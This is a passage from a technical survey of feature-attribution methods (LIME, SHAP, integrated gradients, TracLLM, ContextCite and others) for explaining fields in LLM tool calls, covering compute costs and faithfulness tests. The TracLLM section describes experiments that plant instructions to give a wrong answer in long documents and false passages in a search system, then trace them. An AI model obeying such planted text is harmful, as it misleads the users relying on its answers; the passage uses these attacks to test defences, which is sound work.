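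Speculative decoding then cut the time to 1.1 hours. The program stores the answers it has already seen, and for each new mask it checks in a single pass whether the model would write one of them. It generates a new answer only if this check fails, so the results are the same as with ordinary generation. This should work well for fields, since most altered requests will produce one of a few values.

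### Starting with large features

The simplest way to reduce the computation is to use fewer features. If the program groups the 20 features of the request into 10 phrases, exact Shapley values need 1,024 masks, about as many as the sampled estimate for 20 features, with no sampling error. But if "to Friday" is one phrase, the scores can't separate the effects of the two words.

MExGen, the method of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, recovers some of this detail by splitting only the parts that matter:

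1. Divide the input into sentences and score each one.
2. Rescale the scores so that the lowest becomes −1 and the highest becomes 1.
3. Select up to k sentences whose rescaled scores reach a threshold φ.
4. Split those sentences into phrases or words, leave the others whole, and score the mixture.

The rescaled score of sentence s is

$$\psi_s = 2\,\frac{\xi_s - \min \xi}{\max \xi - \min \xi} - 1$$

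where ξ is the original score. For summaries by a small model, the researchers used k = 3 and φ = 1/3, which means that a sentence must score at least two thirds of the way from the lowest score to the highest. For short passages they split only the top sentence.

For a document of 40 sentences with 20 words each, leave-one-out on every word needs 801 runs. MExGen with leave-one-out needs 41 runs to score the sentences. If it then splits three of them into words, it has 37 sentences and 60 words to score, which takes another 97 runs, for a total of 138. With C-LIME at ten masks per feature, MExGen needs 1,370 runs and scoring every word needs 8,000.

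In the 2025 version of their tests, Monteiro Paes and colleagues gave Partition SHAP at least as many runs as MExGen. MExGen still did better on their deletion test in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. The largest difference was for Llama-3 answering questions about a passage, where MExGen's C-LIME scored 56.4 and Partition SHAP scored 38.5.

Leave-one-out, the version of MExGen that needs the least computation, scored close behind the others. An earlier version of the paper had C-LIME ahead on the Flan-UL2 news summaries, but in the later version leave-one-out and C-LIME both scored 32.1. These tests used summaries and free-text answers rather than filled-in fields, but they give little reason to use more masks unless the input repeats its evidence or its features interact.

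Asking the model to rank the parts of its own input takes even less computation, because it needs only one call. For summaries by Granite-3.3-8B, the model's own rankings scored about half as high as MExGen's when MExGen could use log-probabilities. DeepSeek-V3's rankings did much better on one set of news articles, scoring 13.5, the same as leave-one-out and slightly below C-LIME's 14.1.

In MExGen's first round, leave-one-out can give low scores to repeated evidence, such as two sentences that mention "Paris", and the program then splits neither sentence.

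### Searching long documents

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for the K passages that contributed most to an output, which discards most of the document along the way. The program repeatedly halves the document until it has more than K groups of passages. It then scores the groups, keeps the best K, halves each of those, and repeats until every remaining group is a single passage.

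With 1,024 passages and K = 5, the program first scores 8 groups of 128 passages. It then scores 10 groups in each of seven more rounds, making 78 group scores instead of 1,024 passage scores. If each score is a Shapley value estimated from e random orders, the number of runs grows in proportion to K·e·log n, compared with e·n for scoring every passage directly.

Wang and colleagues tested TracLLM on documents averaging about 11,000 words, which they split into 100-word passages. At five random places in each document, they inserted an instruction to give a particular wrong answer, then checked which passages each method identified as causing that answer. Precision is the share of the identified passages that contained the instruction. The results are for Llama-3.1-8B on questions that require several facts.

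| Method | Precision | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Each passage on its own | 0.94 | 4.2 |
| Single gradient | 0.06 | 8.8 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.17 | 192.1 |
| Shapley values, 5 random orders | 0.68 | 455.9 |
| LIME, 500 masks | 0.72 | 410.7 |
| TracLLM | 0.94 | 403.7 |

The researchers chose the number of orders and masks so that Shapley values and LIME would take about as long to run as TracLLM. The comparison therefore shows that TracLLM is more precise for a similar running time, not that it is much faster. Leave-one-out did badly because removing one copy of the instruction left four others in place.

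The method in the first row is the most useful for reducing computation. It gives the model one passage at a time and measures the probability of the original answer. It matched TracLLM's precision in about a hundredth of the time. It needs about as many runs as leave-one-out, but the model processes 100 words per run instead of 11,000, so the number of runs alone is a poor guide to the computation required. In another test, with false passages planted in a search system, it had a precision of 0.87 in 1.8 seconds, compared with 0.89 in 144 seconds for TracLLM.

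These attacks suit the method because a single planted text was usually enough to produce the wrong answer. The method can fail when the answer depends on two passages, as when one says that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie. For a field, trying single passages first makes sense, followed by a longer search if none of them makes the value likely. A high probability shows that a passage is enough to produce the value, but the model may not have relied on it when the other passages were present.

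TracLLM's search may discard relevant passages if their effects cancel, as when one passage in a group supports "Friday" and another supports "Thursday". Wang and colleagues prove that the search succeeds with exact Shapley values if K is large enough and the output needs either all of the responsible passages or any one of them. Many real cases fall between these two. To reduce noise, the program averages only the largest changes for each group, for example the top 20%. The scores then no longer add up to the total, and they tend to hide evidence against a value.

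### Using fewer masks than features

If only a few features matter, a program can find them with fewer runs than there are features. Suppose one sentence out of 98 determines a value, and each random mask keeps about half of the sentences. Each mask then rules out about half of the remaining candidates, so ten masks will usually identify the right one.

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) fits a linear formula to the log-odds of the original output, using the lasso to set most coefficients to zero. In one example with 98 sentences of context, 32 masks were enough, while leave-one-out would have needed 99 runs. Two sentences accounted for most of the answer, and the measured log-odds fell into four clusters, depending on which of the two were present.

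On summaries and questions, ContextCite with 32 masks matched or did better than leave-one-out, attention and gradients. It can score any stretch of the output with the preceding text held fixed, so it works on a field without changes. The same masks can also be reused for all 8 fields, with a separate formula for each.

The saving depends on the assumption that few features matter. The lasso may give a word with a small but real effect a score of zero. Duplicated evidence is still difficult. When a document contains five copies of an instruction, removing one has a clear effect only if the other four are already missing, which happens in about one random mask in 16. ContextCite, the LIME method in Wang and colleagues' comparison, had a precision of only 0.72 with 500 masks.

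A linear formula also can't show that two words matter only together. SPEX searches for such interactions directly, but needs about 20,000 runs for 100 features. ProxySPEX, a later method by some of the same researchers, needs about a tenth as many for equally accurate results. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) observe in *ProxySPEX* that when several features have a strong joint effect, smaller combinations of them usually do too. In the booking example, "Thursday", "Friday" and "Move … to" have a joint effect, and so does the pair "Thursday" and "Friday".

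ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked inputs and trains gradient-boosted trees to predict the results. These are small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. It then extracts the strongest interactions from the trees. It can also calculate Shapley values from them without running the model again.

Butler and colleagues tested between 2n·log₂n and 8n·log₂n masks for n features, which is 173 to 691 for the 20-feature request and about 1,300 to 5,300 for 100 features. On average, ProxySPEX predicted the model's output on altered inputs about 15% to 25% better than the lasso. It ran about 3 times as fast as SPEX for a small text classifier and 5 times as fast for a model of images and captions. The saving in time was smaller than the saving in model runs, partly because training the trees also takes time.

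The method works less well when a group of words has a joint effect but smaller subsets of it have none. For example, a value might change when exactly one of two words is present, but stay the same when both or neither are. Neither word would then have an average effect to guide the trees. The output is also harder to read than a list of scores, since it took about 200 terms to match the accuracy of the full set of interactions.

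### Training a substitute

The last way to save computation is to train a second model that produces explanations without running the original one. Rezaee and colleagues collect prompts and responses from a service that returns only text, then train a model to recognise which prompt and response sentences belong together. They use this model to train a small network that identifies the prompt sentences behind a chosen response sentence.

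Training the substitute takes 20,000 calls to the service, and explanations after that take none. The paper's version of LIME uses 1,000 calls for a prompt of about 15 sentences, so the substitute saves calls after 20 such prompts. But leave-one-out needs only 16 runs for each one. If the service provides log-probabilities, the substitute saves calls compared with leave-one-out only after 1,250 prompts.

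The substitute was also slightly less accurate. Rezaee and colleagues scored each method by how much better the sentences it selected reproduced the target than the remaining sentences did. They used biographies that Llama-3.1-8B wrote from lists of facts, and a separate model judged whether the new text implied the target. The substitute scored 0.108, compared with 0.123 for leave-one-out and 0.131 for text-only LIME.

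Matching the words of the prompt to those of the response scored 0.060 on this measure. When the researchers used log-probabilities instead, word matching scored 0.725 and the substitute 0.124. They prefer the first measure because the second favours exact wording. But exact wording often matters for a name or date that the model copies into a field, and word matching takes almost no computation.

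The substitute scores only whole sentences, and Rezaee and colleagues describe it as specific to one task. It learns from prompts and responses that occur together, so it may not show what the language model relied on in an unusual case. A new version of the language model would require new training data for the substitute.

### When an explanation is affordable

If a system fills in 10,000 tool calls a day, each from a request with 20 features, leave-one-out on every call takes 200,000 extra forward passes, assuming that the system saves the original probabilities. An organisation that runs its own model could manage this, particularly if it reuses its calculations for the schema and runs the masked requests when demand is low. Using 1,000 masks for every call would take 10 million passes, which is hard to justify when most bookings are correct.

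Explaining only the calls most likely to be wrong or to cause harm takes less compute. Ye and colleagues found that token probabilities already give some indication of which calls are wrong. If the system selects 1% of its calls, running 1,000 masks on each takes 100,000 passes a day, half as many as running leave-one-out on every call. Within a selected call, explaining one field instead of eight cuts the backward passes for integrated gradients from 400 to 50, but it doesn't reduce the number of passes needed with masks.

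Regenerating answers is usually practical only in audits. To measure the total effect of each of the 20 features, an auditor could generate 20 answers for each of the 21 versions of a request, or 420 answers per call. Fifty disputed calls would take 21,000 answers. When the service returns probabilities, an auditor also has time to measure sampling error. Repeating a 1,000-mask explanation with 25 seeds takes 25,000 passes, or about 42 minutes at ten passes per second.

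## Testing whether the explanations are faithful

Nobody has a list of the words a model relied on, so researchers test explanations indirectly. They usually remove the words with the highest scores and measure how far the target score falls. If the scores are faithful, removing "Friday" from the booking request should lower the probability of day = "Friday" more than removing "my" does. Researchers have run such tests almost entirely on classification and free text, not on fields.

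### Measuring the effect of removal

Let f(x) be the target score for the complete input, and let R be the set of features with the highest attribution scores. Comprehensiveness is how far the target score falls without R. Sufficiency is how far it falls when only R remains:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x \setminus R), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(R)$$

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Both depend on how many features R contains. Deletion and insertion avoid that choice by trying every size in turn. If Rₖ contains the top k of n features, then

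$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big[f(x) - f(x \setminus R_k)\big], \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f(R_k)$$

Higher values are better for both. Some papers instead count how often the model's answer changes, and then a low insertion figure is better. The table applies all four measures to the eight invented probabilities for the booking request, with a single feature in R for the first two measures.

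| Ranking | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Friday", "Move … to", "Thursday" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.917 | 0.917 |
| "Friday", "Thursday", "Move … to" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.883 | 0.750 |
| "Thursday", "Move … to", "Friday" | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.317 | 0.317 |

SHAP and leave-one-out both produce the ranking in the top row, so they get identical results even though they give "Thursday" opposite signs. LIME with equal weights produces the same ranking only if the program sorts by signed score. If the program sorts by absolute value, "Thursday" (−0.1625) moves ahead of "Move … to" (0.1375), and LIME's results drop to those in the middle row.

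*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) also uses a measure called infidelity to test the scores themselves. For each altered input, the program adds up the attribution scores of the removed features and compares the sum with the fall in the target score. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the two, so zero is perfect. Over the seven ways of removing features from the booking request, it is 0.032 for SHAP and 0.160 for leave-one-out. If the program removes only one feature at a time, however, it is 0.063 for SHAP and exactly zero for leave-one-out, because the test then repeats leave-one-out's own calculation. Many comparisons of explanation methods have this weakness to some degree, because a method tends to do well on a test that resembles it.

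### Comparing with random words

The main objection to all these measures is that they depend on how the model responds to text with words missing, such as "my Thursday booking Friday". If removing almost any word lowers the model's score, high comprehensiveness is weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

*ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) compares each explanation with random sets of words of the same size. One experiment removed steps from reasoning that models had written, in 120 combinations of model, task and measure. The ordinary measure and the comparison with random steps led to different verdicts in 53 combinations, and in 49 of those only the ordinary measure was favourable. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on a sentiment task, comprehensiveness was 0.86, which looks excellent, but the chosen steps beat only 20% of the random ones.

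For words, their method measures how much of the prediction survives when only the top-scored words remain:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(x_R) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)}$$

Here s(x) is the score for the full text, s(x_R) the score with only the chosen words, and s(∅) the score with no text. In their worked example, a model gives the label "positive" a score of 0.78 for "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" and 0.50 for an empty review. If "gorgeous" and "seductive" alone give 0.72, retention is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79.

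The program then computes retention for 50 random sets of two words. If the explanation beats 46 of them, its win rate is 92%. Even a win rate this high is weak evidence when it comes from a single text. By Basu and Chakraborty's formula, the p-value is (1 + 4)/(50 + 1), or 0.098, so a random choice would do as well about one time in ten. They therefore average over up to 500 texts for each task.

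The test is even less informative for a short request. If an explanation keeps one of the six words in "Move my Thursday booking to Friday", a random choice would pick the best word one time in six. Random explanations would have an average win rate of 42%, not 50%, because the program counts a tie as a loss. One would have to pool the results of many requests to learn anything about how well a method explains the day field.

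Basu and Chakraborty tested attention scores and single gradients on seven language models with up to 8 billion parameters and four English classification tasks, for a total of 56 combinations. With deletion, 18 of these had win rates below 50%, and 14 of the 18 used gradients. In several film reviews, the gradient method gave the most weight to "a" and little or no weight to adjectives such as "gorgeous". However, meaningless scores would fall below 50% about half the time, and nine of the 18 win rates were within five points of 50%, roughly the margin of error. Others were much lower, such as 29.5% for GPT-2's gradients on pairs of sentences.

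These experiments on language models did not include LIME, SHAP or integrated gradients, but a smaller test on BERT included LIME and integrated gradients. On single sentences from film reviews, LIME scored 0.617 for sufficiency (higher is better in this version), integrated gradients 0.492 and a single gradient 0.394. On complete reviews, the single gradient scored highest at 0.519, compared with 0.182 for LIME and 0.149 for integrated gradients. Neither LIME nor integrated gradients significantly beat random words on any complete review. This is weaker evidence against them than it seems, because the test used only 100 random sets per text and corrected for testing 500 texts. The explanations for at least 50 texts had to beat all or nearly all of their random sets before any could count as significant.

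### Deleting words or filling the gaps

Even with random comparisons, we still have to choose how to remove the other words. Basu and Chakraborty also tried infilling, which replaces each removed word with one from another text, after excluding words closely tied to a label. The film review then becomes "gorgeous a seductive an". Retention in the worked example falls from 0.79 to 0.39, and the win rate falls from 92% to 68%.

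The largest change in the real tests came from Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The win rate for attention scores was 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with infilling, while the rate for gradients barely changed, from 83.7% to 83.4%. Attention therefore looks slightly better than gradients if only deletion is used, but much worse if only infilling is used.

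On complete film reviews, infilling usually gave higher win rates than deletion (91.8% against 71.3% for the same model's attention scores), probably because deleting most of a long review leaves little normal text. Such large gaps were unusual. On short texts the median gap was 1.7 points, and switching methods moved attention's win rate across the study's 55% threshold for positive evidence in only 5 of 28 cases. Qwen's attention scores on e-SNLI had a win rate of about 77% with both methods, which is better evidence than a high win rate from one method.

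Replacing words with a special token worked much worse than deletion or infilling. With GPT-2 on sentences from film reviews, attention had a win rate of 59.8% with deletion but only 12.9% with an unknown-word token. A poor result for SHAP could therefore come from the test's replacement token rather than from SHAP's scores. Infilling is also risky for fields, because the random word that replaces "Friday" could be another weekday.

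Basu and Chakraborty also compared the win rates on e-SNLI with the words people had marked as reasons for each label. For three models, the correlation between faithfulness and overlap with the human markings was below 0.04. The samples were large enough to detect a correlation of about 0.14, so a weaker one is still possible. But the result gives no support for using human markings to test faithfulness, or for treating LIME-LLM's high agreement with people as evidence that its explanations are faithful.

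### Keeping the same amount of text

Removal treats every selected word alike, whether it scored 0.9 or 0.4. Soft measures use the size of the scores instead. To measure soft sufficiency, a program sets each token's embedding to zero at random, but keeps a token with a score of 0.9 in 90% of the samples and a token with a score of 0.1 in 10%. For soft comprehensiveness, these shares are reversed. The program then measures the distance D between the model's new next-token probabilities and its original ones:

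$$\text{soft sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\; D_0 - D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0}, \qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0}$$

D₀ is the distance when every embedding is zero. Higher is better for both measures.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that a method that gives high scores to everything can get a better sufficiency result without choosing better words, because it keeps more of the text. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores got a better sufficiency result than integrated gradients (0.132 against 0.089), but they kept an average of 80 tokens, compared with 18 for integrated gradients.

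Their solution is to raise all the scores from a method to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same share of tokens on average. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 keep half of the tokens on average. Squaring them gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which keeps 36% without changing the order of the scores. The program repeats the test for shares from 5% to 95% and summarises the results as the area under a curve. The table gives the averages over three classification tasks and two free-text tasks.

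| Model | Measure | Integrated gradients | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sufficiency | 0.504 | 0.427 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Comprehensiveness | 0.864 | 0.779 |
| Mistral 7B | Sufficiency | 0.458 | 0.365 |
| Mistral 7B | Comprehensiveness | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Sufficiency | 0.601 | 0.510 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Comprehensiveness | 0.366 | 0.377 |

Integrated gradients is clearly better than chance at finding tokens that are enough to keep the prediction, but not clearly better at finding tokens whose removal would change it (comprehensiveness). Its one large lead over random scores in comprehensiveness is for the smaller Llama model, and comes mostly from yes-or-no questions about a passage. For that model, it did very slightly worse than random scores on both sets of film reviews.

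An explanation of a field could also easily have good sufficiency but poor comprehensiveness. Suppose a customer mentions "Paris" twice and the explanation finds only one of the mentions. That mention alone would be enough for the model to write city = "Paris", so sufficiency would be good. Comprehensiveness would be poor, because the model would still write "Paris" from the other mention if the first were removed.

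Huang and Chan used 16 steps for integrated gradients, fewer than the 20 to 300 that its inventors recommend, so more steps might improve these figures. They also found that most methods beat random scores only when the program kept more than half of the text. They can't tell whether the models need that much context or the methods put the most important tokens in the wrong order.

### LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients side by side

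Very few studies test all three kinds of method in the same way on generated text. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) did so with six models of up to 9 billion parameters. For SHAP, it used gradient SHAP, which averages gradients at random points between baselines and the input. It also included occlusion, which blanks out one part of the input at a time, much like leave-one-out.

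The first task was to complete a fact with one word, such as the sport that LeBron James plays. The second was to predict a word, such as "Tokyo", from a related word that came before a distracting sentence. The third was to continue a biography. Each score is the logarithm of the ratio of a method's faithfulness to that of random scores, so zero means the method did no better than chance.

| Method | Facts | Distant words | Biographies |
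|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.44 | 0.48 | 1.54 |
| Gradient SHAP | 0.48 | 1.95 | 1.52 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.48 | 2.25 | 1.78 |
| Occlusion | 0.46 | 3.01 | 3.67 |

All of them beat random scores on average. They score similarly on facts, but occlusion, the simplest, does much better than the others on the other two tasks. These figures are tentative, however, because they use the soft measures without Huang and Chan's correction, so some of the differences may reflect how many tokens each method kept. The results for distant words also probably contain a copying error, since the two Gemma models have identical figures, to four decimal places, for eight of the ten methods.

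Ghasemi Madani and colleagues propose a method that adds noise to embeddings. It scored highest on all three tasks, with 1.81, 5.07 and 5.58. The soft measures also corrupt embeddings, so the test may favour this method.

Shilpika and colleagues compared LIME and gradient SHAP with a score of their own, which comes from probability theory. For the prompt token at position i, it is

$$A_i = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_{v} P(v \mid p_{-i})\, P(r \mid p_{i \to v})}$$

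where p is the prompt and r is the response. The denominator tries every token v in the vocabulary at position i and weights the result by how likely the model considers v, given the rest of the prompt. Suppose the model thinks that the last word of the booking request would be "Friday" 30% of the time and some other day otherwise. If it writes day = "Friday" with a probability of 0.95 when the request names Friday and never when it names another day, the denominator is 0.30 × 0.95 = 0.285. The score of "Friday" is log(0.95/0.285), or 1.20.

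This avoids broken text because each replacement is weighted by how well it fits the context, but it also prevents predictable words from getting a high score. The original token is one of the terms in the sum, so Aᵢ cannot exceed −log P(pᵢ | p₋ᵢ). If "near the Eiffel Tower" makes "Paris" 90% likely, "Paris" can score at most 0.11, however heavily the model relied on it. Shilpika and colleagues observed that tokens with few plausible replacements usually had scores near zero, and took this as a sign of good training. Some of that pattern follows from the formula, regardless of what the model has learned.

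They ran comprehensiveness, sufficiency, deletion and infidelity tests on six models and seven prompts. They report that their score did better than the other methods, or came close to them, in most cases. All six models had fewer than 2 billion parameters, and seven prompts are too few to establish whether LIME or gradient SHAP is more faithful. Their deletion test replaced tokens instead of deleting them, which suits their score because it also comes from replacing tokens. The method is slow because it needs a run for every token in the vocabulary at every position.

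One of their examples is more persuasive than the averages, because the explanation led to a specific prediction about the model that turned out to be right. A small Llama model gave a muddled answer to a question about the Cassini space probe, in a prompt that labelled its text "Passage". Part of that label had a negative score, and the model's probabilities favoured "Sentence" in its place. Changing the label to "Sentence" produced a coherent answer.

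### Good rankings from incomplete scores

On the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE-1B-7B, integrated gradients scores often don't add up as the completeness property requires. Nguyen tested whether the rankings they produce were still useful. The rankings beat random ones on 91% of the target tokens in deletion tests and 78% in insertion tests, using 12 positions and five random orders per target. The size of the completeness error was only weakly related to the result, with correlations of −0.26 for deletion and −0.22 for insertion.

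A completeness check and a deletion test therefore can't replace each other, because an explanation can fail the completeness check and still find the important words. However, the 91% figure may overstate how well the method works, because the generated prefix and the chat markup tokens could also receive scores. The opening token often had a high score, and damaging it could disturb the model for reasons unrelated to the question. The answers were also short free text, and the result could be different for a field where only the customer's words could receive scores.

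According to Nguyen, a faithfulness test should match the question the explanation answers. The program should change only the features that could receive scores, keep fixed whatever the explanation kept fixed, and measure the same target score. If an explanation is about why the model wrote "Friday" and not "Thursday", the test should measure the difference between their log-probabilities. Measuring the probability of "Friday" alone would penalise the explanation for giving low scores to words that made both days more likely. The program should also rescore the original value rather than generate a new call, because a new call would test the total effect when the explanation may concern only the direct effect.

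### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Even a method that satisfies its axioms may not support the conclusions people draw from it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. The theorem also assumes a moderately rich class of possible models, which neural networks easily provide. Under these assumptions, the scores can be no better than random guessing for working out how the model behaves.

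A function of one number is enough to show how this happens. Let the baseline be x = 0 and the input x = 1, and compare two models:

$$f(x) = x, \qquad h(x) = x + 2x(1-x)$$

Both models output 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1, so a complete method gives x a score of 1 in both. But at x = 1, the slope of f is 1 and the slope of h is −1. The extra term in h, 2x(1 − x), is zero at both ends, so it adds nothing to the score, but it reverses the slope near the input. Anyone who uses the score to predict whether a small increase in x will raise the output must give the same answer for both models, and will be wrong about one of them.

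Explanations of fields have the same problem. Two booking models could both give day = "Friday" a probability of 0.95 on the complete request and 0.10 without the last word. One copies whatever day the customer names, while the other writes "Friday" whenever the customer names any day. If the last word is the only feature, it gets a score of 0.85 in both models. A reader can't use that score to predict what either model would write if the customer had asked for Saturday.

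Running each model once on a request for Saturday would answer that question. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly conclude that once people define the task concretely, simply evaluating the model repeatedly can do better than many complex attribution methods. Using "Saturday" as the baseline would also distinguish the two models, because "Friday" would score 0.95 in one and close to zero in the other, but only because that baseline already specifies the change we want to test.

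The theorem shows only that the scores can fail, so Nguyen's 91% doesn't contradict it. Finding words whose removal lowers a probability is also closer to what the scores measure than predicting the model's response to a new word. Nguyen points out that integrated gradients is not complete on the mixture-of-experts model and so falls outside the theorem. LIME usually falls outside it too, because its scores don't have to add up. Falling outside the theorem doesn't make the scores more informative, so it isn't a reason to choose either method.

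Caraker and colleagues' theorem concerns a different limit, which is that rankings are unstable across equally good models. Its core is a four-line contradiction, which they also proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

### When the model answers from memory

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that removal tests are unreliable for large language models because a model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. For example, a model may still predict a review's sentiment after the test has removed every word that expresses sentiment. The paper is about explanations that models write in their own words, but the objection applies equally to attribution scores.

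If an explanation gives most of the credit to the sentiment words and the prediction stays the same without them, the explanation may be wrong, as Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge, and the test should catch that. The result is harder to interpret when a model uses a word in the request but could infer the correct value without it. Suppose a customer asks for "a hotel in Paris, France" and the model writes country = "France". Without the word "France", the model still writes "France", because it can infer the country from "Paris". The deletion test would then mark "France" as unimportant, even if the model had copied the value from the original request.

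A conflicting replacement is more informative. If changing the customer's words to "Paris, Texas" changes the field to "United States", the model must be using the text after the comma. If the field stays the same, the model is probably relying on "Paris" or on a default. An evaluation should include both this result and the deletion result, since the two tests measure different things.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also note that strange input can make a model refuse to answer, and that trivial changes, such as removing a comma, can change its output. The effect of trivial changes can be measured. If deleting a comma lowers the probability of "Friday" by 0.04, a drop of 0.05 after deleting "booking" is weak evidence that the model relied on that word.

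Another response is to allow only changes that training prepared the model to handle. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* calls this condition validity. The paper also requires agreement for an explanation to be faithful, which means that the scores predict the effect of a change to within a stated tolerance. Its model, Steerling-8B, learned to fill in masked tokens, so masking "Friday" produces the kind of input it was trained on.

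This addresses the complaint about broken text, but it doesn't stop the model from answering from memory. Learning to reconstruct masked words may even make a model better at guessing a missing "France" from "Paris". Agreement also has a narrow meaning here, because each input score is defined as the change in the output's logit when a mask replaces one token. The scores therefore predict the effect of removing a single token, but not of removing two together, such as two mentions of "Paris".

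Most models that write tool calls have not been trained on masked text. One could fine-tune them on it first, but then the results would apply to the fine-tuned model. Basu and Chakraborty make this point about an earlier method that uses such fine-tuning, and prefer to test the model that people use. That is the right choice for someone investigating a wrong booking, even though the test then has to use imperfect input.

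### Building cases with a known answer

The tests also need testing, which requires cases where the faithful explanation is known. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) creates such cases by editing the facts a model has learned. For example, one model might be edited so that Rihanna is a researcher, and another so that she is a lawyer. Both answer "No" when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons, so an explanation that mentions research is faithful to the first model and unfaithful to the second. A good measure of faithfulness should give the higher score to the explanation that matches each model's edit.

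All the measures tested in the study often failed to do better than random choice, which would succeed half the time. One of them used SHAP to compare the words behind a model's answer with the words behind its explanation. Measures that gave a continuous score worked better than those that gave only a yes or no. The study covers written explanations and did not test deletion or insertion on attribution scores, but its results are still a reason not to trust a measure only because its definition sounds reasonable.

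Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested attribution scores directly against known edits to the text. They scored features of GPT-2 Small (patterns of activity inside the network) rather than words. When they added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence, the scores identified the features whose activity had changed with an AUC of 0.792. When they deleted the only word that expressed sentiment, the AUC was 0.520, barely above chance. Explanations of empty fields may well have the same problem.

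SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed fairly well with one another, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Their correlations with the measured effect of changing each feature were only 0.20 to 0.28, and the signs of the scores did not reliably predict the direction of the effect. Agreement between methods is thus poor evidence that any of them is faithful. However, part of the gap may arise because the scores explained a small classifier that read GPT-2's internal features, while the measured effects were changes in GPT-2's own preference for "wonderful" over "awful", which is a different question under Nguyen's rule.

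Tool calls make it fairly easy to build test cases where the correct explanation is known. If the customer asks for Saturday but the day field always matches the sample value in the tool description, even after the sample changes from "Friday" to "Monday", the model is copying the sample. A faithful method that can score the tool description must then give the sample a high score. Running LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients on a few hundred such calls would show how often each one finds the source of a copying error. This test doesn't require assuming that if deleting text lowers the probability of a value, the model relied on that text.

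## Findings on slots, entities and tool arguments

As of December 2026, no published study seems to apply LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients together to JSON fields or dialogue state. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) compares integrated gradients, SHAP and an attention method on sentiment classification, and it uses SHAP mainly for qualitative analysis. The nearest evidence comes from studies that label slots or entities in a text, trace single words of an answer, or score the tools an agent can call.

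### Attention for each slot type

Earlier models that jointly detected a user's intent and labelled slots had no way to explain their slot decisions. Gunaratna, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Slot Type Attentions to Improve Joint Intent Detection and Slot Filling*, built explanations into such a model by giving each slot type its own attention weights. They also trained a small binary classifier for each type to mark which words belong to it. In "Find a flight from Los Angeles to New York", the origin classifier should mark only "Los" and "Angeles". The classifiers' outputs feed into the final slot labels, so the attention weights contribute to the predictions they explain.

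In one request, a customer wants to fly "from columbus to indianapolis". When the model labels "indianapolis" as the destination, the weights for that slot type highlight "columbus". Perhaps the model uses the departure city to identify the other city as the destination.

Gunaratna and colleagues tested whether the weights matter by training and running the model with uniform weights. The slot score fell from 97.24 to 96.88 on SNIPS, a set of voice-assistant requests, and from 96.20 to 95.78 on the ATIS flight requests. The researchers take the drop as evidence that the weights carry meaningful information, but it is small, so the weights can't account for much of the model's accuracy.

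Two judges also compared the attention patterns for 40 requests before and after small edits, such as changing "rock music" to "soft music". On a scale from 1 to 3, where 3 means identical, the average rating was 2.87 for ATIS and 2.95 for SNIPS. The patterns were therefore stable, but they can still misrepresent how the model reaches its output.

The method needs a model trained with these extra parts and a fixed list of slot types, so it can't simply be added to an existing language model. It also labels only words in the request, so it can't explain a value that doesn't appear there. The idea of explaining each slot separately does carry over to generative models, where each field can have its own target score.

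### Intents need different words from slots

An intent is the kind of request a user is making, such as booking a restaurant. Pimparkhede and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Main Predicate and Their Arguments as Explanation Signals For Intent Classification*, studied explanations of intents in about 21,000 requests from ATIS and SNIPS. A program marked the words that should explain each intent, usually the main verb and its object. In a question about where to watch a television show, it marked "watch television show". Three language experts who saw only the marked words from a sample of requests chose the right intent 96.3% of the time for ATIS and 97.8% for SNIPS.

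The researchers then trained five models. They applied integrated gradients to all of them and LIME to all except GPT-2, and compared the five highest-scoring words with the marked ones. The table gives the results for BERT, which classified 97.2% of ATIS requests and 98.3% of SNIPS requests correctly.

| Requests | Method | F1 against marked words | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
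| ATIS | Integrated gradients | 0.315 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| ATIS | LIME | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| SNIPS | Integrated gradients | 0.412 | 0.68 | 0.008 |
| SNIPS | LIME | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.005 |

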